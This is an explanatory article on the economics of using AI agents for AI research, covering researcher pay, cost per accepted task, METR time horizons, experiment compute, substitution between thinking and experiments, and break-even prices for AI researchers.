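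But this is an average for everyone already there, and an additional researcher might add much more or much less. Revenue per employee had been $1.4 million a year earlier, and the staff can't have become nearly five times as good in twelve months. Most of the increase must have come from better models and more customers, which also depended on chips and on work done in earlier years.

### When pay is higher than output

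Pay can also exceed the value of a researcher's work, especially at the top of the market. When several labs bid for the same person, the one that most overestimates them is likely to win. Suppose a researcher is worth $10 million a year to any of four labs, which estimate the value at $6 million, $8 million, $12 million and $14 million. The estimates are right on average, but the highest bidder has to pay just over $12 million to outbid the next, so it loses about $2 million a year. Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful bidder allows for it by offering less than its own estimate, but that is hard when the company is behind and in a hurry.

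Labs also pay researchers to stay, but some leave anyway. 凤凰网科技's account of Tulloch's departure lists Barret Zoph and Luke Metz as well as Tulloch and Yu. Zoph and Metz had both left OpenAI the month before, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up. When researchers move this often, a lab may have to raise the pay of 20 people to keep the two who would otherwise leave, without getting any more work from the other 18.

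A researcher's cost is harder to estimate once employees can sell their stock. Fore reports that Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company announces its 2026 earnings. Someone with $17.5 million in shares could sell $1.75 million on the first day, which is more than the average employee costs in a year. That person can easily afford to leave, so the lab may have to offer much more to keep them, even though their research is worth no more than before.

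A lab may also hire someone partly to keep them away from a competitor. If a researcher would add $5 million a year to the lab's own work, and would cost it $4 million a year in lost business by working for a rival, the lab can justify paying up to $9 million a year. Running another instance of an AI doesn't take a researcher away from a competitor, so an AI that did identical research would be worth only $5 million a year to the lab, or $2,500 an hour. Using the researcher's $9 million pay as the benchmark would overstate the AI's value by $4 million a year.

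It is hard to tell how much of the Meta hires' pay was of this kind. Yu's team released a reasoning model, an image generator and a video generator between April and August 2026, and Meta's recent models have been competitive. But no outsider can separate one researcher's contribution from the rest of the team's work and the chips they used.

Pay probably understates the value of most researchers. Labs don't compete hard for them, and a small improvement in how a lab uses its chips would cover the cost of many of them. The largest packages are a much less reliable guide to value, because they can include what a lab pays to outbid rivals, keep a team together or weaken a competitor. A lab can better estimate the value of its own researchers by asking what it would pay for the same research if no rival could hire the person who did it.

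## Converting hourly cost into cost per finished task

To convert the AI's hourly price into a price per finished task, a lab has to know how long the AI takes, how often it succeeds and how much human time goes into checking the result.

### Paying for the failures

Suppose a task would take a researcher eight hours. At $645 an hour, the average cost of an Anthropic employee including stock, the work is worth $5,160. The lab gives the task to an AI instead. Each attempt costs $200 to run, and half of the attempts succeed. A researcher spends an hour checking each attempt, which costs another $645. If the work is wrong, the lab discards it and starts again.

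The lab pays for the attempt and the check every time, whether or not the work is good. With a success rate of one half, it needs two attempts on average to get one good result. More generally, the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the success rate, so:

cost per accepted result = (attempt cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

($200 + $645) ÷ 0.5 = $1,690

That is about a third of what the researcher would cost. The most the lab could pay for an attempt without losing money is the figure that brings the cost per result up to $5,160:

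attempt cost = 0.5 × $5,160 − $645 = $1,935

Checking accounts for $1,290 of the $1,690 cost per result, so even a free AI would save the lab only another $400. If the checker costs $1,290 an hour, the cost per result rises to $2,980 and the break-even cost per attempt falls to $1,290.

The AI's hourly cost enters through the length of the attempt. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the AI takes two hours over the eight-hour task, the four hourly prices from earlier give these results:

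| AI's cost per hour | Cost per attempt | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | $1,330 |
| $100 | $200 | $1,690 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,290 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $41,290 |

At $1,000 an hour, the AI costs $130 more than the researcher, so a small increase in its speed would make it cheaper. If it finished in one hour instead of two, an accepted result would cost $3,290.

The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. In practice, some tasks are beyond a given model. METR found that on tasks of about the length GPT-5 could complete half the time, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A lab that kept retrying would never finish the tasks GPT-5 failed every time.

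A sensible lab would give up after one or two attempts and hand the task to a person. If it tries once, it pays $845 for the attempt and the check, and half the time it also pays the researcher $5,160:

$845 + 0.5 × $5,160 = $3,425

With GPT-5's pattern and even odds on the mixed tasks, a second try leaves the average cost almost unchanged at $3,418, and a third raises it to about $3,555. The saving is therefore about a third of the researcher's cost, compared with two-thirds under the simple formula. The break-even cost of an attempt is still $1,935, because an attempt pays for itself if its chance of success multiplied by the value of the task covers the cost of the attempt and the check, whether or not a retry would work.

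### Errors that the check misses

Suppose the checker accepts one wrong result in ten instead of catching every failure. Half of all attempts are wrong, so 5% of all attempts are wrong but accepted. The lab now accepts 55% of attempts, and the cost per accepted result falls to $1,536. Careless checking makes the AI look cheaper, so a lab should calculate the cost per correct result.

It should also count the damage. A colleague may spend a week building on a faulty measurement, or the lab may start a training run with the wrong settings. If the average missed error costs $20,000, or about 31 hours of a researcher's time:

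cost per correct result = (attempt cost + checking cost + chance of a missed error × damage) ÷ success rate

($200 + $645 + 0.05 × $20,000) ÷ 0.5 = $3,690

The missed errors more than double the cost of the work and lower the break-even cost per attempt from $1,935 to $935. If the average error did more than about $34,700 of damage, the lab would lose money even at $200 per attempt.

Extra checking lowers the cost per correct result only when errors are expensive enough. Suppose three hours of checking, rather than one, would reduce missed errors from one in ten to one in fifty. At $20,000 an error, the cost per correct result would rise to $4,670. At $100,000 an error, it would fall from $11,690 to $6,270, though a careful person would still cost less. People also make mistakes that nobody catches, so the AI's cost should include only the errors beyond those a person would have made.

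A single error can spread to work that depends on it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematical results in October. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it, and it revised 14 others. In research data from the same month, OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop", which suggests that they were already spending time sorting good output from bad.

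### How success falls as tasks get longer

A lab can record how often its AI succeeds, but anyone estimating the cost in advance has to predict the success rate, usually from the length of the task. The standard measure is the model's time horizon. This is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

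To measure a model's horizon, METR hires skilled contractors to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It therefore measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish much faster.

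The best model in the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. By November 2026, the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Estimates for individual models are much less certain than that trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long people take. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor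 of 2.3.

The horizon gives the success rate at only one length. To extend it to others, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the time a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive element, and the time horizon is the half-life:

success rate = 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)

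An agent with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on half of eight-hour tasks, a quarter of 16-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 32-hour tasks, because doubling a task's length squares the success rate. It would reach 80% success only on tasks up to about a third as long as its horizon, and 99% only on tasks up to about a seventieth as long, or roughly seven minutes.

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, the agents are poor at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. The human contractors seemed to be better at this. About half of them succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, fewer than 1% would have succeeded on 12-hour tasks, but more than 20% did.

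A reanalysis of METR's data in early 2026 then found that the agents' failure rates are not constant either. It added a second number, k, to the formula:

success rate = 0.5^((task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Estimates of k were mostly around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was 0.37. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because k was below 1 for every AI model. Agents therefore do better than Ord had suggested on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

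The difference can determine whether a lab should give the AI a long task. The table below is for an agent with an eight-hour horizon and assumes that running and checking costs grow in proportion to task length, with eight hours' work costing $845.

| Task length | Researcher's cost | AI's cost per result, constant failure rate | AI's cost per result, declining rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
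| 2 hours | $1,290 | $251 | $286 |
| 8 hours | $5,160 | $1,690 | $1,690 |
| 16 hours | $10,320 | $6,760 | $4,830 |
| 32 hours | $20,640 | $54,080 | $16,600 |

For a 32-hour task, the AI costs well over twice as much as a person if its failure rate is constant, but a fifth less if the rate declines. The AI is cheaper for tasks of up to about 21 hours with a constant rate and about 40 hours with a declining one. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive calculator, lets users make this kind of comparison with their own figures.

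Cheaper inference would raise that limit only slightly. If the AI cost nothing to run, checking would still cost an eighth as much as the researcher, and under a constant failure rate the limit would rise only from 21 hours to 24. Doubling the time horizon instead would raise it to 42. A lab could also split a 32-hour task into four eight-hour pieces and check each one, which would cost $6,760 under either model, far less than a single 32-hour attempt. But this works only if someone can check each piece separately, and METR deliberately chooses tasks that don't divide easily.

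There are reasons to distrust both curves. Ord pointed out that mixing easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to decline even if it is constant within every task, because the long tasks on which agents succeed tend to be the easy ones. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of the same length, which makes this quite likely. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

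The curves are least reliable where a lab needs near-certainty. The reanalysis found that the declining-rate model and METR's curve fit about equally well. But according to Ord, the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time is 20 times as long under one as under the other. For work that has to be right nearly every time, a lab has to measure the failure rate directly.

### Success on a lab's own research

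METR's tasks are tidier than most research. They come with complete instructions, and a program can score the answers. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged the overall quality of their work instead of relying only on automatic tests. METR's contractors were also new to the projects, so a two-hour task in its data might take someone who works on the project every day much less time.

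OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its researchers gave to agents. For the September report, it had an AI system judge whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have needed, and it excluded cases with unclear outcomes. In November, OpenAI published new estimates of how often agents finished tasks without help. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October, this rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

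With the same $200 attempt and one-hour check, an accepted result on an eight-hour task would cost $6,500 at the March rate, more than a researcher would cost. At the October rate it would cost about $2,410, less than half the cost of a researcher. The most the lab could spend on each attempt and still break even would rise from $26 to $1,161. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Better choices would still save the lab money, but they wouldn't mean that the agents could do the rest of the work.

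Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long, so these figures also allow a rough test of the two failure models. Given the 46% success rate on the shorter tasks, a constant failure rate predicts 21% success on the longer ones, and a declining failure rate with k at 0.6 predicts 31%. The actual success rate was 35%. For the March data, the models predict 5% and 11%, and the actual rate was 13%. The declining-rate model is clearly closer in both cases, though researchers may have delegated only the long tasks that looked easy.

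Success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. With the same costs per attempt, a successful result would cost about $1,070 for monitoring and $3,380 for inference and serving code.

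*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the internal data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, Naam found that benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark estimates were extrapolated from another index, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, the gap is large enough that a lab shouldn't use a benchmark horizon to predict success on its own work. With a 27-hour horizon, agents should complete well over half of eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed about a third.

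The 35% leaves out tasks that an agent finished with help. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. A person might have pointed out a wrong assumption or told the agent to try another approach. OpenAI did not publish how long these interventions took, so their cost is unknown.

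An example shows how much they might matter. Suppose an agent succeeds alone on 35% of eight-hour tasks. On the other 65%, a researcher spends an hour helping, and the agent then succeeds on a little over half of them, bringing the total success rate to 70%:

($200 + $645 + 0.65 × $645) ÷ 0.7 = about $1,810

That is $600 cheaper than leaving the agent alone and accepting only the 35%. Helping would be worthwhile until it took about two hours per task. So an AI that needs frequent intervention can still be worth buying if the interventions are short. But frequent intervention limits how many agents one researcher can supervise, and a lab can't remove that limit by buying more chips.

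### What an attempt costs

The figure of $200 per attempt is an assumption, and people disagree about whether the real cost rises as models take on longer tasks. The disagreement began with hourly costs that Ord calculated from METR's chart by dividing the spending limit a model needs to reach a time horizon by that horizon.

At low spending limits, extra money lengthens the horizon quickly. Each model then reaches what Ord calls its sweet spot, where it gets the longest horizon per dollar, and after that returns diminish. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its sweet spot and $13 an hour near the limit of its abilities. o3 cost $40 an hour at its sweet spot and $350 near its limit.

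Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend shows when AI can first do a task at any price, and businesses will have to wait longer for a price they can afford.

A 2026 online reply used METR's data to reach the opposite conclusion. Its author estimated the ratio of AI cost to human cost for each run from the tokens it used. For successful runs on tasks close to a model's time horizon, the ratio was typically about 3%, and it was no higher for newer models than for older ones. The author also recalculated the horizons, counting runs that went over a set budget as failures. Even with a budget of 1/32 of the human cost, these horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024.

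Both analyses can use the same runs and still disagree, because a spending limit is different from a typical cost. Suppose a model's work costs $5 per hour of human work. To reach a measured horizon of 1.6 hours, the model has to succeed on some four-hour tasks, which cost $20 each. Dividing $20 by 1.6 gives $12.50 an hour, two and a half times the true figure. If the most expensive of those four-hour successes cost $80, the limit has to be $80, and the result rises to $50 an hour. In the actual data, GPT-5's typical successful run on a one-to-two-hour task cost $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The reply estimates that the method overstates costs by between 9 and 64 times, an error too erratic for the results to show a trend.

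The reply's method suits a lab better, because a lab pays for the tokens a run uses, not for the limit the lab sets. But 3% understates the cost of a finished task because it leaves out failed runs. If every success comes with one equally expensive failure, the ratio doubles to 6%, and failed runs were a large expense for some reasoning models, including o1 and o3. The successful runs may also have been unusually cheap for their length.

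The cost estimates behind the ratio are also rough. METR's data gave only the total number of tokens, so the author assumed an even split between input and output, though the results were close to the exact costs METR recorded for a few tasks. Some estimates may be too high, since METR was trying to get the best performance and a lab could probably do some of the same tasks for less. Neither analysis includes the cost of checking the work.

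A break-even attempt of $1,935 on an eight-hour task is equal to about $242 per hour of human work. Here is what the competing estimates would mean for that task, with half of attempts succeeding and an hour of checking each:

| Source of estimate | AI's cost per hour of human work | Cost per attempt | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figure for o3 near its limit | $350 | $2,800 | $6,890 |
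| Ord's figure for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks | $120 | $960 | $3,210 |
| The reply's 3%, for a $120-an-hour engineer | $3.60 | $29 | $1,350 |

Only the figure for o3 is higher than the cost of a frontier-lab researcher, and that figure may be several times too high. If the reply is right, checking makes up about 96% of the cost of an accepted result, and a lab would gain more from making the work easier to check than from making the AI cheaper.

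But the reply doesn't rule out an expensive first human-level system. It measured what models cost on tasks they could already do, and its author thinks the first such systems may well cost more than people. To get one early, a lab would have to push a model beyond its usual limits, where Ord's chart shows that each extra dollar buys less. The lab could afford to spend much more than usual, because $242 per hour of human work is about 67 times the typical cost of a successful run in the reply.

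## Adding the cost of experiments

So far, the cost of a finished task has included running the AI and checking its work. Most research also needs experiment compute, the chips used for training and test runs, because thinking alone rarely shows whether an idea works. Those runs cost the same whether a person or an AI planned them.

Experiments also use a large share of a lab's chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Experiments here include every run that did not directly produce a released model.

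### What one researcher's experiments cost

An exchange on an online forum illustrates how these costs compare with the cost of thinking. One commenter imagined managing 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, each working a quarter of the time and otherwise waiting for experiments. Their output would cost about $400,000 a year. Another commenter pointed out that if the lab spent the same amount on experiments, each copy would have $8,000 a year, enough to rent about one chip for the 18 hours a day it is waiting. The question is then whether 50 unreliable researchers with one chip each would discover more than a few top researchers with tens of thousands of chips.

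The first commenter replied that a lab would probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the AI, and possibly far more. If each researcher had 2,000 chips at $2 an hour, the bill would be:

2,000 chips × $2 × 8,760 hours = about $35 million a year

That is about 27 times the $1.29 million that Anthropic's average employee costs.

Few researchers can have that many chips to themselves. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and more than that in the third quarter alone. The third-quarter rate is about $39 billion a year. If a quarter of Anthropic's 5,300 employees were researchers, that would be about $30 million per researcher, but most of the spending probably goes to serving customers.

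Nobody outside the company knows what share of its computing goes to experiments. Inference Magazine guessed that a typical lab uses 10% of its computing for experiments, which would give each researcher about $3 million a year. It also guessed that 40% goes to everything other than serving customers. If nine-tenths of that went to experiments, as in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, each researcher would have about $11 million. Based on these two figures, an average researcher's experiments would cost between two and eight times as much as the average employee. The 2,000-chip example is closer to what the leader of a large project would use.

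### A better director and an extra one

Suppose an AI takes over the direction of those 2,000 chips and uses them 10% better, so that the lab learns as much as it would have learned from 2,200 chips under the old director. The improvement is worth what the extra 200 chips would have cost:

200 chips × $2 = $400 an hour, or about $3.5 million a year

The chips run day and night, so the lab gains $400 for every hour of the year, and more if the chips' opportunity cost is above $2. An AI that cost $100 an hour and worked all year would have to improve the use of the chips by 2.5% to cover its cost. At $1,000 an hour, it would need a 25% improvement.

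The value of an improvement depends on how many chips the AI directs. An average researcher runs $3 million to $11 million of experiments a year, so the same 10% improvement is worth only about $34 to $122 an hour.

Small differences in quality can also outweigh large differences in price. An AI at $10 an hour would cost $87,600 a year, about $1.2 million less than the person it replaced. But if it used the 2,000 chips 10% less effectively, the lab would lose $3.5 million worth of research.

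Adding a researcher differs from replacing one because the lab has to find chips for the extra experiments. If it gives each new AI its own 2,000 chips, the chips cost $4,000 an hour, so it hardly matters whether the AI itself costs $10 or $100 an hour. If the lab has no spare chips, the new AI's experiments displace someone else's. For example, if a lab can test 100 ideas a month and its staff already propose 300, adding five AI researchers who propose another 150 doesn't increase the number of tests. The lab gains only if some of the new ideas are better than the ones it would have tested, and if someone can tell which they are.

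So the shortage of chips that makes a better director valuable also makes an extra researcher less useful.

### How easily thinking replaces experiments

How much less useful depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily a lab can make up for fewer experiments with more thinking, or the reverse. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a lab trying to keep its costs down will use about 2% more computing per researcher if the elasticity is 2, and the same amount as before if it is 0.

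When the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions. Suppose every idea takes a week of thinking and one test run, and the lab has ten researchers and enough chips for ten runs a week. With 100 researchers it would still finish ten ideas a week.

If thinking replaces experiments easily, the additional researchers can design tests that answer several questions at once, or work out from old results which ideas will fail. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula that covers both cases. With an elasticity of 2 and equal weights on thinking and experiments, it becomes:

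research output = (½ × √experiments + ½ × √thinking)²

Both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. If thinking rises tenfold and experiments stay the same, output is (0.5 + 1.58)², or about 4.3 times as much research. The table gives the results for other amounts of thinking and for an elasticity of 0.5, where replacing one input with the other is possible but hard.

| Thinking, with experiments unchanged | Research output, elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
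|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 2 times | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 1.00 | 1.98 | 30 |

The middle column matches another example from the forum exchange. Suppose researchers spend half of an eight-hour day writing code and half waiting for training runs. If they wrote code ten times faster, the same work would take 4.4 hours, so they would get 1.82 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, they could at most double their output.

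For a lab that wants a handful of AI researchers, the row for 1.05 times matters most, because it describes a lab with 100 researchers that adds five. The gain is about 2.5% at an elasticity of 2, 2.4% at 0.5, and still 2.2% at 0.1. It disappears only when the proportions are completely fixed. The elasticity therefore has little effect on the gain from the first five AI researchers, though it matters much more for the gain from the thousandth.

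The weights matter more for such a small addition, because a 5% increase in thinking raises output by roughly 5% times the weight on thinking. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a lab divides its budget well, this weight equals thinking's share of research spending. They cite one estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With that weight, adding five researchers would raise output by only about 1.6%. In the 2,000-chip example, the researcher accounts for less than 4% of the spending, so the gain would be under 0.2%.

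### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. For each lab and year they collected the number of employees, their pay, the price of computing and the size of the training runs, which gave them 27 observations. They looked at how computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

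When they measured research compute in raw operations, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make thinking a good replacement for experiments. When they instead counted how many experiments a lab could run at the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from 0, which would mean that research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions.

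The answers conflict because the price of a computing operation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Suppose the price per operation halves and the largest training runs use ten times as many operations. An experiment of a fixed size then costs half as much, but one the size of the largest training run costs five times as much.

Over the decade, labs spent a growing share of their money on computing rather than wages. They may have been replacing people with computing because it was getting cheaper, or paying more for experiments they couldn't do without because those were getting more expensive. The right explanation depends on whether researchers have to test ideas at close to full size.

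The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had almost no direct information about research compute. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. As a result, the number of frontier-sized experiments in their data never changes, though the estimate of −0.10 is supposed to show how labs adjust that number. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

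Epoch AI estimates that experiments at the same company in the same year used nine times as much computing as final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training, since many experiments are themselves training runs. The level of the true ratio wouldn't affect the results if the ratio had stayed constant, but there is no evidence that it did.

The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in all these checks, but with an elasticity below 1, a shortage of chips eventually limits research however much thinking a lab adds. Labs may also have bought more computing because they had learned that larger models worked better, regardless of price, which would make thinking and computing look more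 interchangeable than they are.

Later work has not produced a better number. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute teams get, then compare the results, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

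Doubling may be too small a change for us to learn much from the survey. In the table above, twice the thinking gives 33% more research at an elasticity of 0.5 and 46% more at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the cases better, because the gains would be 82% and 333%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes an elasticity of 0.61 from *GATE* and uses it for how easily one research task can replace another, such as writing code instead of analysing results. It is therefore not a third estimate of the same elasticity. Tadepalli deliberately leaves experiment compute out of the model.

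### The compute-bottleneck objection

Whitfill and Wu's low estimate supports doubts that AI researchers could speed up progress much. If ideas eventually need large experiments, a lab that automated all its thinking would soon run out of chips to test the AIs' ideas. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and expects it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence mixed. They accept that a limited supply of chips could prevent a runaway acceleration if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. But researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs to large ones in some cases, and further research might improve those methods.

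A lab could use the computing for one frontier-sized run to do 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size. But Whitfill and Wu's model shows why shrinking experiments might help only once. If the largest model grows tenfold and the experiments have to stay at a thousandth of its size, each experiment needs ten times the computing. To keep computing from limiting research, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

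More efficient training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. A method that halves the computing needed for a given result makes every experiment cheaper, but it also lets the lab train a more capable frontier model on the same chips. If the experiments have to scale up with that model, the lab can't run any more of them than before.

Another reply is that AI could choose experiments better. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems are sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

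Choosing better ideas to test could save a lot of computing. If one idea in ten works and each test costs $12,000, a lab spends $120,000 on tests for every success. An AI that picked ideas well enough for one in five to work would cut that to $60,000. Whitfill and Wu argue that careful design and selection can replace some experiments, but they don't measure how many. A lab would still want to test a promising idea at large scale before using it in an expensive training run.

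Even if all these replies fail and research needs fixed proportions of thinking and experiments, five AIs that get more out of the existing chips would still be valuable, because they would relieve the shortage instead of adding to it.

### Wasteful and careful researchers

Whether an AI relieves the shortage depends on how it works. Suppose a project needs 40 hours of thinking and some test runs, each using 500 chips for 12 hours:

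500 chips × 12 hours × $2 = $12,000 a run

The table compares a human researcher with two hypothetical AIs, a cheap one that runs unnecessary experiments and an expensive one that plans each run carefully. All three reach the same result. The figures leave out failed attempts and checking to isolate the effect of experiments.

| Who does the project | Cost of thinking | Number of runs | Cost of runs | Total |
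|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher at $645 an hour | $25,800 | 5 | $60,000 | $85,800 |
| Wasteful AI at $100 an hour | $4,000 | 10 | $120,000 | $124,000 |
| Careful AI at $1,000 an hour | $40,000 | 3 | $36,000 | $76,000 |

The wasteful AI saves $21,800 on thinking, which pays for one unnecessary run but not two. With five unnecessary runs, it would be the most expensive of the three even if its thinking were free. The careful AI costs $14,200 more than the researcher for the same thinking, but it saves $24,000 by avoiding two runs.

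An AI agent could easily become wasteful. It can write the code for another test in minutes, so trying every setting may take less effort than working out which ones matter. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of coding agents, though the company also had more computing power than before. The count doesn't measure how many of the additional experiments were informative.

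Catching bugs is a more certain way to save chips. Suppose a run has a one-in-five chance of containing a mistake that would ruin it, and an hour's review by an AI finds half of such mistakes:

average saving = 0.2 × 0.5 × cost of the run

For a $12,000 run, the one-hour review saves $1,200 on average, so it barely pays for itself if the AI costs $1,000 an hour. For a $672,000 run, which uses 2,000 chips for a week, it saves about $67,000, or more than $33,000 if someone would have noticed the mistake halfway through. The review would be worth buying even if the AI cost $10,000 an hour.

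An AI can also watch a run while people sleep. If the 2,000-chip run fails at one in the morning and nobody notices until nine, the lab wastes eight hours of computing, worth $32,000. An AI at $100 an hour would cost $800 to watch the run for those eight hours, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss every 40 nights.

Labs already use agents for this kind of work. OpenAI reports that its use of agents to monitor runs and provide technical help increased notably between January and August 2026. Staff said agents were very good at troubleshooting its research systems. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that researchers were getting their experiments working with less help from colleagues, but OpenAI doesn't say how many chips this saved.

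A lab that compares AI researchers only by their token bills would miss all these differences, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of METR's agent runs. The lab should also charge each AI for the chips its experiments use, at the same rate for every AI and person. The wasteful AI's bill would then include the $120,000 it spent on experiments as well as the $4,000 it spent on tokens.

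## Calculating the break-even price for a handful of instances

The break-even price depends on what the lab would do without the AI. It might pay a person to do the same work, leave the work undone, or use the chips for something else. This gives three tests:

- Replacement: does the AI cost less than a person for the same output?
- Addition: is the extra output worth more than it costs, whoever else the lab employs?
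- Best use: would the chips earn more serving customers or running other experiments?

An AI researcher is worth running if it passes either the replacement test or the addition test. In both, the lab should set the cost of the AI's chips at what they would be worth in their best other use, so an AI that would otherwise pass either test can fail because of the best-use test.

### Replacing a researcher

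The replacement test needs three numbers. W is the researcher's hourly cost. The AI's relative output, q, is how many hours of a researcher's work it completes per hour of running, counting only work the lab accepts. Supervision, s, is the human time spent per hour of running, including explaining the task and checking the result.

An hour of the AI's work saves the lab q × W and costs it s × W in supervision. The break-even price is the difference:

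P = W(q − s)

Suppose the AI does 80% as much as a researcher in an hour and needs six minutes of supervision. With the $645 benchmark:

P = $645 × (0.8 − 0.1) = about $450 an hour

This AI would be a bargain at $100 an hour, but at $1,000 it would cost more than twice what it saves. If the researcher and the supervisor each cost $1,030 an hour, the break-even price would rise to about $720 an hour.

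The formula gives the same result as the earlier calculation for an eight-hour task. Each two-hour attempt produced four hours' worth of accepted work on average and took an hour to check, so q was 2 and s was 0.5. The break-even price is therefore about $968 an hour, or $1,935 per attempt.

The table shows how the price changes with output and supervision.

| AI's relative output | 6 minutes of supervision per hour | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
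|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $194 | $65 | −$65 |
| 0.8 | $452 | $323 | $194 |
| 2 | $1,226 | $1,097 | $968 |

A negative price means the lab would lose money even if the AI were free, because supervising it takes longer than doing the work. An expensive system can break even only if it is fast. With six minutes of supervision, it would have to do the work of 1.65 researchers to be worth $1,000 an hour, and the work of nearly 16 to be worth $10,000.

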